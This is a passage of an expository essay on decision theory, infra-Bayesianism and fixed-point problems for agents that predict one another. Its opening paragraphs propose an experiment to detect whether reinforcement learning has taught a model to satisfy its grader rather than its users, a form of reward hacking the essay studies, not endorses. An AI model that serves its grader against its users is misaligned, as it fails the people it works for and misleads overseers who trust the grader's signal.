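One can also infer an agent's goal by giving it known beliefs and seeing which goal its choices then serve. Suppose researchers want to know whether reinforcement learning has taught a model to do what its users want or to do whatever its grader rewards. The model's ordinary behaviour seldom shows which goal it has learned, because graders usually reward what users want, so both goals usually lead to the same actions.

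The researchers could separate the two goals by training the model to believe that its grader wants one thing and its users want another. The model could then do what the grader wants only by giving up what it believes the users want, so its choice would distinguish between the goals. They could repeat the test on versions saved at successive stages of training to see whether the model increasingly does what the grader wants.

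Such an experiment would avoid unidentifiability by supplying the model's beliefs, one of the two unknowns, much as Richens and Everitt supply the other by assuming the utility function. The inference would depend on how well the researchers instilled those beliefs. If later versions learned the fact about the grader more firmly than the fact about the users, they would side with the grader more often even if they cared about it no more than earlier versions did. The comparison would also rank only the goals that the researchers thought to contrast. A model that pleased the grader as a means to some other goal would make the same choices as one that cared about the grader for its own sake.

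## Choosing when the environment predicts the choice

An observer who can predict an agent's choices can act on the prediction before the agent chooses. For example, an operator might run a copy of the drone's program in a simulator and trust the drone with valuable parcels only if the copy leaves its receiver connected. The standard model leaves this out because its environment responds to the agent's actions, not to the policy that produces them. Decision theorists disagree about what an agent should do once somebody has predicted its choice, usually using a puzzle that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969 to argue their positions.

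### Newcomb's problem

An agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds \$1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either \$1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only box B. A predictor with a good record has already put the million in box B if she expected the agent to take only that box, and left it empty otherwise.

*Evidential decision theory* tells an agent to choose the act that would be the best news. Let $q$ be the probability that the predictor is right. Given that the agent takes one box, its expected winnings are $1{,}000{,}000\,q$. Given that it takes both, they are $1{,}000+1{,}000{,}000\,(1-q)$. One box is better when

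$$1{,}000{,}000\,q>1{,}000+1{,}000{,}000\,(1-q)\iff q>0.5005,$$

so a predictor who is right 50.05% of the time is almost good enough. At 99%, one box is worth \$990,000 and two are worth \$11,000.

Under *causal decision theory*, an agent chooses the act that causes the best results. The agent can no longer change what is in box B. If $p$ is the probability that the box is full, taking it alone is worth $1{,}000{,}000\,p$, and taking both is worth \$1,000 more, whatever $p$ is. A causal agent therefore takes both boxes, but the predictor can follow the same reasoning, so the agent usually finds box B empty.

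Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) propose a third rule in *Functional Decision Theory*. The agent treats its decision as the output of a mathematical function and asks which output would be best. An accurate predictor has in effect computed the same function, much as two working calculators give the same answer to the same sum. If the output were "one box", the prediction would very probably be "one box" too. At 99% accuracy, the agent again compares \$990,000 with \$11,000 and takes one box.

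The three theories use the same utility $V$ but differ in how the agent imagines an act $a$. In the table, $\mathrm{do}(\cdot)$ means setting one variable directly and recalculating only what depends on it, and $f$ is the agent's decision function.

| Theory | Quantity to maximize | What the agent needs as input |
|---|---|---|
| Evidential | $\mathbb E[V\mid a]$ | A joint probability distribution over acts, predictions and outcomes |
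| Causal | $\mathbb E[V\mid \mathrm{do}(a)]$ | The distribution and a graph of what causes what |
| Functional | $\mathbb E[V\mid \mathrm{do}(f=a)]$ | The distribution and a graph that also shows which facts depend on which computations |

### Three theories and their troubles

Evidential agents treat every correlation between an action and an outcome as if the action influenced the outcome. Suppose a lesion makes people love smoking and also gives 99% of them a fatal cancer, while people without the lesion have a 1% risk. Smoking itself is harmless and worth \$1,000 to the agent, and escaping cancer is worth \$1,000,000. If smokers have the lesion and abstainers do not, the expected payoffs are the same as in Newcomb's problem, \$990,000 for abstaining and \$11,000 for smoking. The evidential agent therefore abstains, even though abstaining does not lower its risk of cancer.

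Defenders reply that the agent can feel its own craving. Once it has taken the craving into account, lighting a cigarette is no further evidence of a lesion, so it may as well smoke. The drawback of this "tickle defence" is that, as Yudkowsky and Soares note, an agent following the resulting version of the theory also takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

The standard complaint against causal agents is that they end up poor. Their defenders reply that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality, and that one can invent a problem to reward any bad rule. For example, a predictor could pay only those agents who pick the option that comes first in the alphabet. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that Newcomb's predictor pays for a predicted act regardless of how the agent reaches its decision, and that any agent can perform that act.

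More awkwardly for the theory, a causal agent would choose to stop following it. Before the prediction, the agent would sign a contract to take one box, because signing would cause the predictor to fill box B. It would not sign a contract to give up smoking. Some causal decision theorists accept that a rational agent may be inconsistent over time in this way. This is harder to accept in a machine that can rewrite its own program, because its designers could not count on it to keep the decision rule they gave it.

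Adam Elga has raised a separate dilemma for causal decision theory in a deterministic world, where the laws of nature act rather like a predictor. Fusco's *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* defends the theory using the fact that a causal agent's view of its options can change with its beliefs about what it will choose.

Functional decision theory gives the intuitively attractive answer in both problems, but it requires an operation that nobody knows how to define in general. An agent that takes one box must work out what would happen if its function returned "both". This supposition is mathematically false, like supposing that 6,288 + 1,048 equals 3,159. The proof-searching agent ended up with \$5 instead of \$10 because it reasoned from a falsehood. Theorists call such suppositions *logical counterfactuals* and have no agreed account of them.

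Yudkowsky and Soares avoid the problem by requiring someone to supply the graph, and point out that causal decision theory needs a graph too. But Pearl has shown how to infer a causal graph from observation and experiment, and they concede that no one has done the same for dependence on computations. They call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. It matters in cases between a perfect simulation and a lesion, such as when the predictor relies on what the agent once wrote about Newcomb's problem. Whether the agent should take one box then depends on whether the graph has an arrow from the agent's decision function to the prediction, and the theory has no rule for deciding whether to draw one.

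### Choosing a policy in advance

In another puzzle, XOR blackmail, a house has a 1% chance of termites, which would do \$1,000,000 of damage. A blackmailer who knows whether the house has termites and can predict what the owner will do sends a letter only if the house is clean and the owner will pay \$1,000, or it has termites and the owner will not pay. An owner who follows evidential decision theory pays on getting the letter, because paying is evidence of a clean house. Yet owners who would pay lose 0.99 × \$1,000 + 0.01 × \$1,000,000 = \$10,990 on average, while owners who would refuse lose \$10,000.

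Causal agents refuse the blackmailer, but both causal and evidential agents fail the *counterfactual mugging*. A perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, she asks the agent for \$100. On tails, she gives it \$10,000 if it would have paid on heads. An agent that has seen heads gains nothing by paying, so both kinds of agent refuse, but an agent that would pay gains \$4,950 on average.

An *updateless* agent picks the policy that looks best before it observes anything, then sticks to it, so it refuses the blackmailer and pays the mugger. Yudkowsky and Soares also prefer a version of their theory that chooses among policies. An obvious objection is that the agent knowingly hands over \$100 for nothing. Updateless decision theorists can reply that an agent that would not pay on heads could never have won on tails. On the podcast AXRP, Kosoy said that nobody had fully formalized updateless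 decision theory before infra-Bayesianism, which handles at least a very large class of such problems.

### Credal sets and the worst case

Kosoy and Appel developed infra-Bayesianism for a broader purpose, which is to let an agent learn when, like Emmy, it cannot hold a full model of its world. Predictors are a special case. An agent that could fully predict its predictor could do the opposite of whatever she foresaw, so none of the agent's hypotheses can describe her completely. (When each side tries to predict the other, the predictions have to be consistent, which is a matter for topology.)

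The first step is to allow a hypothesis to leave some probabilities unspecified. Suppose the world is an endless string of bits, and the agent suspects that every even-numbered bit is 0. A Bayesian hypothesis must also assign probabilities to the odd-numbered bits, and these may be badly wrong if something far more complicated than the agent produces those bits. The set of *all* distributions in which the even-numbered bits are 0 expresses the agent's suspicion without assuming anything about the odd-numbered bits. This is a credal set, a set of distributions that is closed (it contains its limits) and convex (it contains every mixture of its members).

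In the second step, the agent chooses by valuing each option at its expected utility under the least favourable distribution in the set. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) illustrates this with an urn whose mix of colours is unknown. If the agent puts the probability of red between 0.3 and 0.7, it values a bet that pays \$100 on red at \$30, and the opposite bet at \$30 too. A Bayesian who sees no difference between the colours has to value each bet at \$50, exactly as for an urn known to be half red, but real people systematically depart from this.

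An infra-Bayesian agent has many such hypotheses and gives each a prior weight $w_i$. Hypothesis $i$ assigns a credal set $K_i(\pi)$ to every policy $\pi$, and the agent maximizes

$$\sum_i w_i\min_{P\in K_i(\pi)}\mathbb E_P[U].$$

It averages over hypotheses, as a Bayesian does, and assumes the worst only about what each one leaves open.

Updating takes more care. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, Appel and Kosoy's first account of the theory, gives an example in which an agent sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". In one possible environment, it earns 1 for matching the coin and 0 otherwise. In the other, it earns 0.5 on tails whatever it says; on heads, it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". The agent assigns no probabilities to the two environments.

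Before the toss, always saying "tails" guarantees an average of 0.5, while matching the coin guarantees only 0.25. If the coin lands heads and the agent then updates each environment separately, either word could yield 1 or 0, so the two look equally good and the agent no longer has a reason to follow the better plan. To fix this, the agent can keep, for each environment, the expected utility it would have received on tails, which is 0.5 in the first and 0.25 in the second. Adding these to what it can still get gives a worst case of 0.25 for "heads" and 0.5 for "tails", as before the toss. Beliefs must therefore include an extra number alongside each distribution so that the agent can update without abandoning its plan.

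### Newcomb's problem as a learning problem

*Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism*, part of Brittany Gelb's series *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, treats Newcomb's problem as a game the agent plays repeatedly against a perfect predictor. The hidden state contains the policy the predictor expects, and the agent's hypothesis leaves open which policy that is. If the agent acts as predicted, it gets the corresponding payoff. If it does anything else, the model treats the situation as a logical contradiction and assigns it zero probability.

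| | Predictor expects one box | Predictor expects both | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | \$1,000,000 | Contradiction | \$1,000,000 |
| Agent takes both | Contradiction | \$1,000 | \$1,000 |

Gelb measures outcomes as losses between 0 and 1, so missing probability counts as zero loss, the best possible result. The worst case therefore never contains a wrong prediction. Appel and Kosoy originally got the same effect by giving the agent an infinite reward, "Nirvana", whenever it defied the prediction.

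An agent that considers this hypothesis must converge on taking one box to keep its regret low. Here an ordinary learner could find the same answer by trial and error, since one-boxers get paid more. In XOR blackmail, the payoff also depends on what the owner would have done in situations that did not come up, and the method still works. On a scale where losing \$1,000,000 counts as 1, Gelb finds a worst-case loss of 0.01 for refusing and about 0.011 for paying.

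Ruling out wrong predictions may seem to build the answer into the model. A later note on Appel and Kosoy's post says that Nirvana began as a "weird hack that happens to work" but now follows from the most elegant form of the mathematics. This answers the objection that Nirvana is inelegant, but the modeller must still include the hypothesis that the predictor is reliable. The agent can learn whether that hypothesis is true, whereas functional decision theory offers no way to learn whether its graph is correct.

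The method excludes some problems. In one, both boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills box B only if she expects the agent to leave box A behind when it sees box B full. An agent with that policy ought to get \$1,000,000. But the hypothesis also allows that she expected the agent to take both boxes. She then leaves box B empty, and because the agent never sees it full, nothing the agent does can contradict her prediction. In the worst case, box B is empty under either policy, so the agent has no reason to adopt the policy of leaving box A behind.

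Gelb's closing theorem requires a condition called *pseudocausality*, which rules out dependence on what an agent would do in situations that never occur. The condition allows some transparent versions, such as one where the predictor empties box B only when she expects the agent to take both boxes on seeing it *empty*. In that version, the agent's choice would expose a wrong prediction, and the agent can get \$1,001,000.

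A little noise helps with the harder version. Suppose the predictor fills box B by accident in 1% of rounds. An agent she has misjudged then has a 1% chance per round of proving her wrong, and the chance that she goes 500 such rounds without being contradicted is below 1%. Over a long run, even the worst case can contain only a small share of wrong predictions. The exclusion may also be acceptable, because a learner has to drop a hypothesis when it sees something the hypothesis rules out. It is hard to see how the learner could act on that hypothesis in a situation the hypothesis excludes.

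### How fast such an agent can learn

An agent that plans for the worst can still act, because it assumes the worst only within each hypothesis. A drone that planned for the worst without limit would never take off. But one hypothesis may be that rotors fail on at most one flight in a thousand, whatever else happens, and a drone that has learned this can fly.

Learning theorists make the reply precise through regret, which here means the gap between what the agent earns and what it could have *guaranteed* itself had it known the true hypothesis. This standard is easier to meet than matching the best action in hindsight, and an agent may meet it while missing opportunities that no hypothesis describes. But Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, point out that several hypotheses can be true at once, and that an agent with low regret on all of them earns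 at least about as much as the most favourable one guarantees.

Infra-Bayesian decision-estimation theory gives conditions under which low regret is possible. A good action either earns nearly as much as the best one or helps to tell the hypotheses apart. The theory defines a coefficient that measures how much an agent could still lose, when it chooses its actions as well as possible, if the true hypothesis is one that those actions can barely distinguish from its current estimate. If the coefficient shrinks as some power of the permitted error, and the agent can estimate well enough, then its average regret per round goes to zero at a power-law rate. If the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power, no algorithm achieves such a rate.

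The estimates come from an imaginary betting market. Each hypothesis is a bettor, and the algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth never changes. If the odds stayed bad, a true hypothesis would profit steadily until its wealth exceeded that total, which is impossible, so the odds cannot stay bad for long. Another bettor profits whenever the estimates of reward are too high.

Appel and Kosoy reduce the growth of regret over $T$ episodes from about $T^{2/3}$ to about $\sqrt T$ for decision processes with a fixed number of states, where an adversary picks each transition from a set that the agent has to learn. Ignoring constants, this lowers regret after a million episodes from 10,000 to 1,000. However, their algorithm isn't computationally efficient. In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, Kosoy and Pathak (2026) give a polynomial-time algorithm with regret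 of about $\sqrt T$, but only for a narrow class of problems in which the agent repeatedly picks a point in a ball and unknown linear equations constrain the average outcome. They also prove that several slight generalizations are NP-hard.

Kosoy (2025), in *Ambiguous Online Learning*, studies prediction without rewards or probabilities. The laws of physics limit where a car can be a moment from now, but they do not determine what the driver will do. The learner therefore predicts a set $\alpha$ of possible outcomes, and the prediction counts as correct if

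$$y\in\alpha\subseteq h^*(x),$$

where $y$ is what happens and $h^*(x)$ is the set that the true hypothesis allows in situation $x$. The second condition stops the learner from playing safe by predicting that anything might happen. Kosoy proves that, up to logarithmic factors, the number of mistakes the best learner makes in $N$ rounds can grow in only three ways, depending on the class of hypotheses: it stays below a constant, grows like $\sqrt N$, or grows like $N$. The proof assumes that one of the hypotheses is true, although that hypothesis may leave a great deal open.

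### A first implementation

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, May 2026) presented the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent, for small problems in which nothing carries over from one round to the next. Given a single distribution, the agent behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent, as it should.

The agent was tested on Newcomb's problem with \$1 in the transparent box and either \$10 or nothing in the opaque one. With these payoffs, taking only the opaque box is better when the predictor's accuracy is above 0.55, and the agent switched to that choice at that threshold. But it was given the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so the experiment tested its decision rule and not its ability to learn.

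In another test, one arm of a gambling machine paid out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and a second arm with one between 0.4 and 0.8, and the probabilities could change every round. The agent always chose the second arm, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4. The Bayesian agents it beat were each certain of one extreme combination of probabilities. As Aryal and colleagues acknowledge, a Bayesian agent that spread its belief evenly over the allowed range would also have chosen the second arm.

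The most informative test had two arms that gave a reward of 1 with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. In a "risky" world the better arm occasionally gave a penalty of 1,000, and in a "safe" world it did not. The infra-Bayesian agent had no estimate of how likely it was to be in a risky world. The baselines were a greedy Bayesian agent, which picks the arm with the highest expected reward, and one using Thompson sampling, which draws a hypothesis at random according to its probability and acts as if it were true.

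| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Its prior for "risky" | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 4.0% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 99% | 4.0% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 65.0% | 609.6 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 99% | 7.5% | 28.8 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 64.5% | 595.2 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |
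| 1% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 1.5% | 1.6 |

The cautious agent did better than Bayesian agents with a badly wrong prior and no better or worse than a greedy agent with the right prior. It did poorly in mostly safe worlds, with a regret of 39.6. Each round on the worse arm adds 0.4 to regret, so this is equivalent to 99 rounds on that arm. The reply to the objection that the agent is too cautious fails here, because an agent that never pulls the better arm never learns that it is safe.

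The test also leaves out the case infra-Bayesianism is meant for, in which no hypothesis fully describes the world. The Bayesian agents had the true world among their hypotheses but gave it too little weight. Aryal and colleagues add that their agent's regret still grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so it does not yet achieve the rates proved possible in the theory papers.

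## Topological spaces of agents that observe one another

In Newcomb's problem, only one side predicts the other. When two agents predict each other, each one's choice depends on the other's, and the two predictions have to be consistent. Suppose two delivery drones meet in a narrow corridor, and each can read the other's program before deciding whether to give way. The first gives way with the same probability as the second, and the second gives way with the probability that the first does not. If both must choose with certainty, no pair of choices fits both rules. If they can randomize, and $a$ and $b$ are their probabilities of giving way, then $a=b$ and $b=1-a$, so each drone gives way half the time.

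The pair $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ is a fixed point of the function that takes a pair of predictions and returns the drones' responses to them. Topology, the study of which points in a space count as near one another, has general theorems about when fixed points exist. Scott Garrabrant, who devised Cartesian frames, used topology to ask whether a population of agents that observe one another could include every possible policy.

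### An agent for every policy

A map is *continuous* if a small enough change in the input changes the output as little as you like, and it is a *surjection* if it reaches every point of its target. A *function space* is a space whose points are functions, where two functions are near each other, roughly, if their values are. The space of continuous functions from $X$ to the numbers between 0 and 1 is written $[0,1]^X$.

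In *Formal Open Problem in Decision Theory* (2017), Garrabrant takes $X$ to be a space of agents. Each agent observes one other agent and then chooses between two actions, such as giving way or not. Write $f_A(B)$ for the probability that agent $A$ gives way when it observes agent $B$. The policy of $A$ is then the function $f_A$ from $X$ to $[0,1]$, and $f$ is the map that takes each agent to its policy. Garrabrant's question is whether there is a space $X$ with a continuous surjection

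$$f:X\to[0,1]^X.$$

Continuity means that a small change to an agent makes only a small change to its policy. Surjectivity means that every continuous policy belongs to at least one agent.

At first sight no such space can exist, because there seem to be too many policies. Here are three drones that do not randomize, where 1 means that the drone in the row gives way to the drone in the column:

| | Meets A | Meets B | Meets C |
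|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **B** | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **C** | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| *Missing policy* | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The missing policy treats each drone the opposite way that drone treats its own copy. It differs from A's policy in the first column, from B's in the second and from C's in the third. A larger table has the same problem, because every new drone also meets its own copy. This is Georg Cantor's diagonal argument, and it depends on the drones not randomizing. A drone that gives way to its own copy half the time can have the opposite policy, because $1-\tfrac12=\tfrac12$.

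### The theorems of Lawvere and Brouwer

In 1969 William Lawvere found the pattern that diagonal arguments share. Suppose that every continuous map from $X$ to some space $Y$ is the policy $f_A$ of some agent $A$. Then every continuous map $g$ from $Y$ to itself has a fixed point. The proof takes three lines:

1. Define a policy $h$ by $h(B)=g(f_B(B))$.
2. Some agent $A$ has this policy, so $f_A(B)=g(f_B(B))$ for every $B$.
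3. Let $B$ be $A$ itself. Then $f_A(A)=g(f_A(A))$, so $f_A(A)$ is a fixed point of $g$.

For the three drones, $Y$ contains only 0 and 1, and $g$ swaps them. Since $g$ has no fixed point, no table of this kind can be complete. Higuchi (2025) shows in *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem* that if we admit every function, continuous or not, a complete table exists only when $Y$ has a single element. With $Y=[0,1]$, for example, the function that sends 0 to 1 and everything else to 0 has no fixed point. Garrabrant's question is therefore interesting only because it requires the policies to be continuous.

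Some choices of $Y$ fail even when policies are required to be continuous. If the drones choose a compass heading instead of a probability, $Y$ is a circle. Turning every heading 90 degrees to the right is continuous and changes every heading, so by Lawvere's theorem no space of agents contains every continuous policy for choosing headings. The policy "fly 90 degrees to the right of the heading this drone would take on meeting its own copy" is always missing. Garrabrant recommends testing constructions on the circle, since any that would work equally well there must contain a mistake.

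Every continuous map $g$ from the interval $[0,1]$ to itself has a fixed point. This is the one-dimensional case of Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which covers closed balls in any finite-dimensional space. To prove it for the interval, note that $g(y)-y$ is continuous, at least 0 when $y=0$, and at most 0 when $y=1$, so it must equal 0 somewhere. Lawvere's theorem therefore produces no contradiction for $[0,1]$.

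If Garrabrant's space existed, Lawvere's theorem would prove Brouwer's theorem for the interval. This is Garrabrant's second reason for wanting such a space, since agent foundations relies on both kinds of theorem. Lawvere's pattern underlies Gödel's incompleteness theorem and Löb's theorem. Brouwer's theorem and its relatives are used to prove that games have Nash equilibria, in which every player's strategy is a best response to the others'.

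Some spaces contain a representative of each of their own continuous maps. In one of Higuchi's examples, inputs and outputs are sets of numbers, and an agent is a set of instructions such as "always output 4" or "output 7 once the input contains both 1 and 2". Each instruction has a code number, so an agent is itself a set of numbers that another agent can take as input. Every continuous map from inputs to outputs belongs to some agent. Continuity, in the special sense used here, implies that a larger input can add outputs but never remove any. An agent therefore cannot do the opposite of what it observes, so the diagonal argument does not apply. The example does not answer Garrabrant's question, because its outputs are sets rather than probabilities.

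### An agent that mirrors its opponent

*The Ubiquitous Converse Lawvere Problem* (Garrabrant, 2017) applies such a space to a prisoner's dilemma between agents that can read each other. A player who cooperates loses 1 and the other player gains 2, and $f_A(B)$ is now the probability that $A$ cooperates with $B$. $A$'s expected payoff is $2f_B(A)-f_A(B)$.

A "true FairBot" would match each opponent's probability of cooperating with it. If that probability is $p$, each player's expected payoff is $2p-p=p$. The opponent therefore does best by always cooperating, and nobody can exploit the FairBot.

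Surjectivity alone almost achieves this. For any fixed agent $A$, the policy "treat every $B$ as $B$ treats $A$" is continuous, so some agent $A'$ has it. But $A'$ may differ from $A$, so an opponent could cooperate with $A$ and defect against $A'$, and $A'$ would still cooperate with it.

Garrabrant closes the gap with a stronger requirement. A continuous map $f$ is *ubiquitous* if, for every continuous map $g:X\to[0,1]^X$, some agent $x$ satisfies $f(x)=g(x)$. Every ubiquitous map is surjective, since $g$ may send every agent to the same policy. Now let $g$ send each agent $B$ to the policy $g_B(A)=f_A(B)$, which treats every $A$ as $A$ treats $B$. Ubiquity supplies an agent $F$ with $f_F=g_F$, and so, for every agent $A$,

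$$f_F(A)=g_F(A)=f_A(F).$$

The agent $F$ is the FairBot. The same reasoning produces an UnfairBot, which cooperates with probability $1-p$ when its opponent cooperates with probability $p$. When the two meet, each cooperates half the time, like the drones in the corridor. FairBots that decide by searching for proofs do not randomize, so a matching UnfairBot would create a paradox for them.

The definition doesn't determine what a FairBot does when it meets its own copy. In that case the equation becomes $p=p$, which holds for every $p$, so two FairBots satisfy the definition whether they always cooperate or always defect against each other.

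### Spaces that cannot work

Garrabrant originally asked for a *homeomorphism*, which is stronger than a surjection because it pairs every policy with exactly one agent and is continuous in both directions. Sam Eisenstat showed that this is impossible. With a homeomorphism, Lawvere's proof would give a continuous procedure for choosing a fixed point of $g$, so a small change in $g$ would move the chosen fixed point only slightly. Given $g$, we would form the policy $h$, find the one agent $A$ that has it, and read off the fixed point $f_A(A)$.

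No procedure can choose a fixed point for every continuous map from an interval to itself so that the choice varies continuously with the map. *Homotopies and the universal fixed point property* (Szymik, 2012) shows this with a family of maps from $[0,3]$ to itself, one for each $t$ between 0 and 2. The map for $t$ equals 1 until $x$ reaches $t$, then rises steadily to 2 at $x=t+1$ and stays there. Its only fixed point is 2 when $t$ is below 1 and 1 when $t$ is above 1, so the fixed point has to jump as $t$ passes 1, even though the maps change continuously.

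This argument does not apply to surjections in general, because several agents may share a policy and there need not be a continuous way to choose among them. It does rule out one promising approach. Commenters on Garrabrant's post pointed out that domain theory, a branch of theoretical computer science, supplies spaces that are homeomorphic to the space of their own continuous self-maps. Such a space would solve the problem if it contained a copy of $[0,1]$ and some continuous map sent the whole space onto that copy and left the copy's points fixed. But a space of this kind has a continuous choice of fixed points, by Lawvere's proof, and Szymik proves that the copy would then have one too. The interval has no such choice, so the approach fails whenever the correspondence is a homeomorphism.

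In the comments on *Formal Open Problem in Decision Theory*, David Simmons proved that the answer is no for every space with a distance, provided that "continuous" means *uniformly* continuous. For a uniformly continuous policy, the input precision needed to achieve a given output precision is the same everywhere. This is a natural condition for an agent whose computing budget does not depend on whom it meets. The idea of the proof is to construct, for any $f$, a policy that needs more precise input than $f$ does.

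Simmons also estimated how many bits it takes to specify an agent's policy when only simple policies are allowed. If each agent is an infinite string of bits, there are $2^{2^n}$ yes-or-no policies that depend only on the first $n$ bits of the other agent, so it takes at least $2^n$ bits of an agent's own string to determine which one it has. When $n$ is 20, that is more than a million bits. To predict such an opponent, an agent might therefore have to read far more than the $n$ bits that the opponent reads.

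Another result keeps ordinary continuity and rules out particular spaces. In the comments under Garrabrant's post, Stuart Armstrong suggested building $X$ from countably many open intervals, but later found that this fails, as does every other manifold (a space that looks like ordinary $n$-dimensional space close up). The proof considers only how policies treat a single convergent sequence of agents. A manifold consists of countably many *compact* pieces, in each of which any infinite set of points clusters somewhere. A continuous $f$ sends each piece to a compact set of policies, whose responses all settle down along the sequence at a common rate. But near any policy there are others that settle later than that rate allows. A compact set of policies therefore never contains a policy together with all its near neighbours, and countably many such sets cannot cover the space of policies.

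This result applies most directly to present-day machine learning. A neural network with $n$ real-valued weights is a point in $n$-dimensional space. If behaviour varies continuously with the weights, no fixed architecture includes a network for every continuous policy towards other networks of that architecture. This remains true when architectures of every finite size are pooled, because the proof also covers countable unions of manifolds.

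### An unsettled general answer

These results do not rule out very large or irregular spaces. Rupert McCallum at first claimed that one such space worked, but Alex Mennen found a problem. In *Brouwer Fixed Point Theorem as a Corollary of Lawvere*, McCallum (2020) instead argues from ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, that no space works. The argument assumes that the space of policies has a topology in which $f_A(B)$ varies continuously with the policy and $B$ together. Lawvere's proof constructs a fixed point directly from $g$ and the surjection, whereas Brouwer's theorem has no constructive proof in general. McCallum therefore tries to derive a contradiction by building a restricted model of arithmetic that contains both the surjection and a continuous map from $[0,1]$ to itself with no fixed point in the model.

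The last step looks doubtful. The model has to contain every number that a program can compute from data already in it. Let $g$ be any continuous map of the interval in the model. If some fraction $q$ satisfies $g(q)=q$, the model contains a fixed point. If none does, a program can determine for each fraction $q$ whether $g(q)$ lies above or below $q$, and can compute a fixed point by repeatedly halving the interval, so the model again contains one. *The Countable Reals* (Bauer and Hanson, 2024) mentions a continuous map that has no fixed point in a computable setting of this sort, but that map acts on a square.

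McCallum also offers a substitute that uses one set of agents with two topologies. Each agent is an uncountably long string of bits. The first topology applies when other agents observe the agent, and two strings count as near in it if they agree at some finite set of positions. The second, finer topology applies to the agent's own policy, and it requires the strings to agree on a whole initial segment, which may be infinitely long. McCallum constructs a continuous surjection from the agents with the second topology to the policies that are continuous in the first, but concedes that such a large space may be implausible for practical use.

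Lawvere's proof needs an extra condition in this setting, because its first line uses $B$ both as an agent with a policy and as something to observe. Any quantity that varies continuously with an agent's policy and observed string together must also vary continuously with the observed string alone. For the interval, this condition seems to make the construction fail. Such quantities include enough measurements of a policy to determine which policies are near one another, so the policy itself would have to vary continuously in the coarser topology. But the agents form a compact space in that topology, and the continuous image of a compact space is compact. Since the space of policies is not compact, the map from agents to policies could not reach every policy.

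Neither half of the preprint has had much visible scrutiny. Mennen's reply to McCallum's announcement, *Scott Garrabrant's problem on recovering Brouwer as a corollary of Lawvere*, corrects only a side remark about computable orderings. Higuchi's survey (second edition, October 2026) sets out McCallum's conditions but doesn't reproduce the proofs. The negative answer is well supported for manifolds and for uniformly continuous policies, but the general question still appears open.

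### Matching Pennies

One commenter on Garrabrant's post doubted whether agents should be continuous. In Matching Pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. Suppose the matcher can observe the probability $p$ that its opponent will show heads. Its best response is tails when $p$ is below one half and heads when $p$ is above it. This policy is discontinuous at one half, so a space of continuous agents does not contain a perfect matcher.

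Excluding it lowers the chance of winning only slightly, however. A continuous matcher could show tails whenever $p$ is below 0.48, heads whenever $p$ is above 0.52, and raise its probability of heads steadily in between. Its chance of winning is then never more than 0.005 below the best possible, and a narrower ramp would reduce the loss further. In general, where the best response switches from one action to another, the two actions are about equally good, so a blend of them loses little. But a narrower ramp requires the agent to read its opponent more precisely, and Simmons's results concern this precision.

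A more serious difficulty arises if both players use sharp best responses. If the matcher always shows heads, the other player always shows tails, so the matcher should switch to tails, then the other player should switch to heads, and the cycle repeats. Game theorists resolve this by having both players randomize evenly. Reflective oracles apply the same solution in a theory of agents as programs.

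### Oracles that randomize at the jump

An oracle, in computability theory, is an imaginary device that a program can consult for answers it might be unable to compute. Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced *reflective* oracles in 2015. A program sends the oracle a question of the form "does program $M$ output 1 with probability greater than $p$?", where $M$ may consult the same oracle. The oracle's answers obey two rules:

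- If $M$ outputs 1 with probability greater than $p$, the answer is yes.
- If $M$ outputs 0 with probability greater than $1-p$, the answer is no.

In all other cases, the oracle may answer at random with any probability. For a program that always halts, this happens only when its probability of outputting 1 is exactly $p$.

Suppose each player in Matching Pennies asks the oracle whether the other shows heads with probability greater than one half, then plays its best response to the answer. If the matcher showed heads more than half the time, the other player would always show tails, so the matcher would always show tails too, which is a contradiction. Showing heads less than half the time leads to a similar contradiction. Both players must therefore show heads with probability exactly one half. At that probability the oracle can randomize, and it answers each player yes or no with equal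 probability.

Such an oracle exists by Kakutani's theorem, which extends Brouwer's theorem to maps that assign a set to each point. Here the map assigns to each table of answer probabilities the set of tables that would be correct if the programs consulted that table. At a threshold any probability is correct, so each set is convex, as Kakutani's theorem requires. The theorem then implies that some table belongs to its own set, and that table is a reflective oracle.

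In *Reflective oracles as a solution to the converse Lawvere problem* (2017), Eisenstat used reflective oracles to answer Garrabrant's question "in spirit". Agents are programs, and maps must be computable with the help of the oracle instead of continuous. Eisenstat proves that one such map from programs to policies reaches every computable policy.

The main obstacle is that a program may run forever, in which case it has no policy. Eisenstat's key lemma converts any program into one that almost surely halts and has the same output probabilities wherever the original halted. The new program runs a binary search for the original's probability of outputting 1. It queries the oracle on whether this probability exceeds one half, then, depending on the answer, whether it exceeds one quarter or three quarters, and so on. After each query it tosses a coin, and on heads it stops and outputs 1 if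 the oracle's last answer was "yes" or 0 if it was "no".

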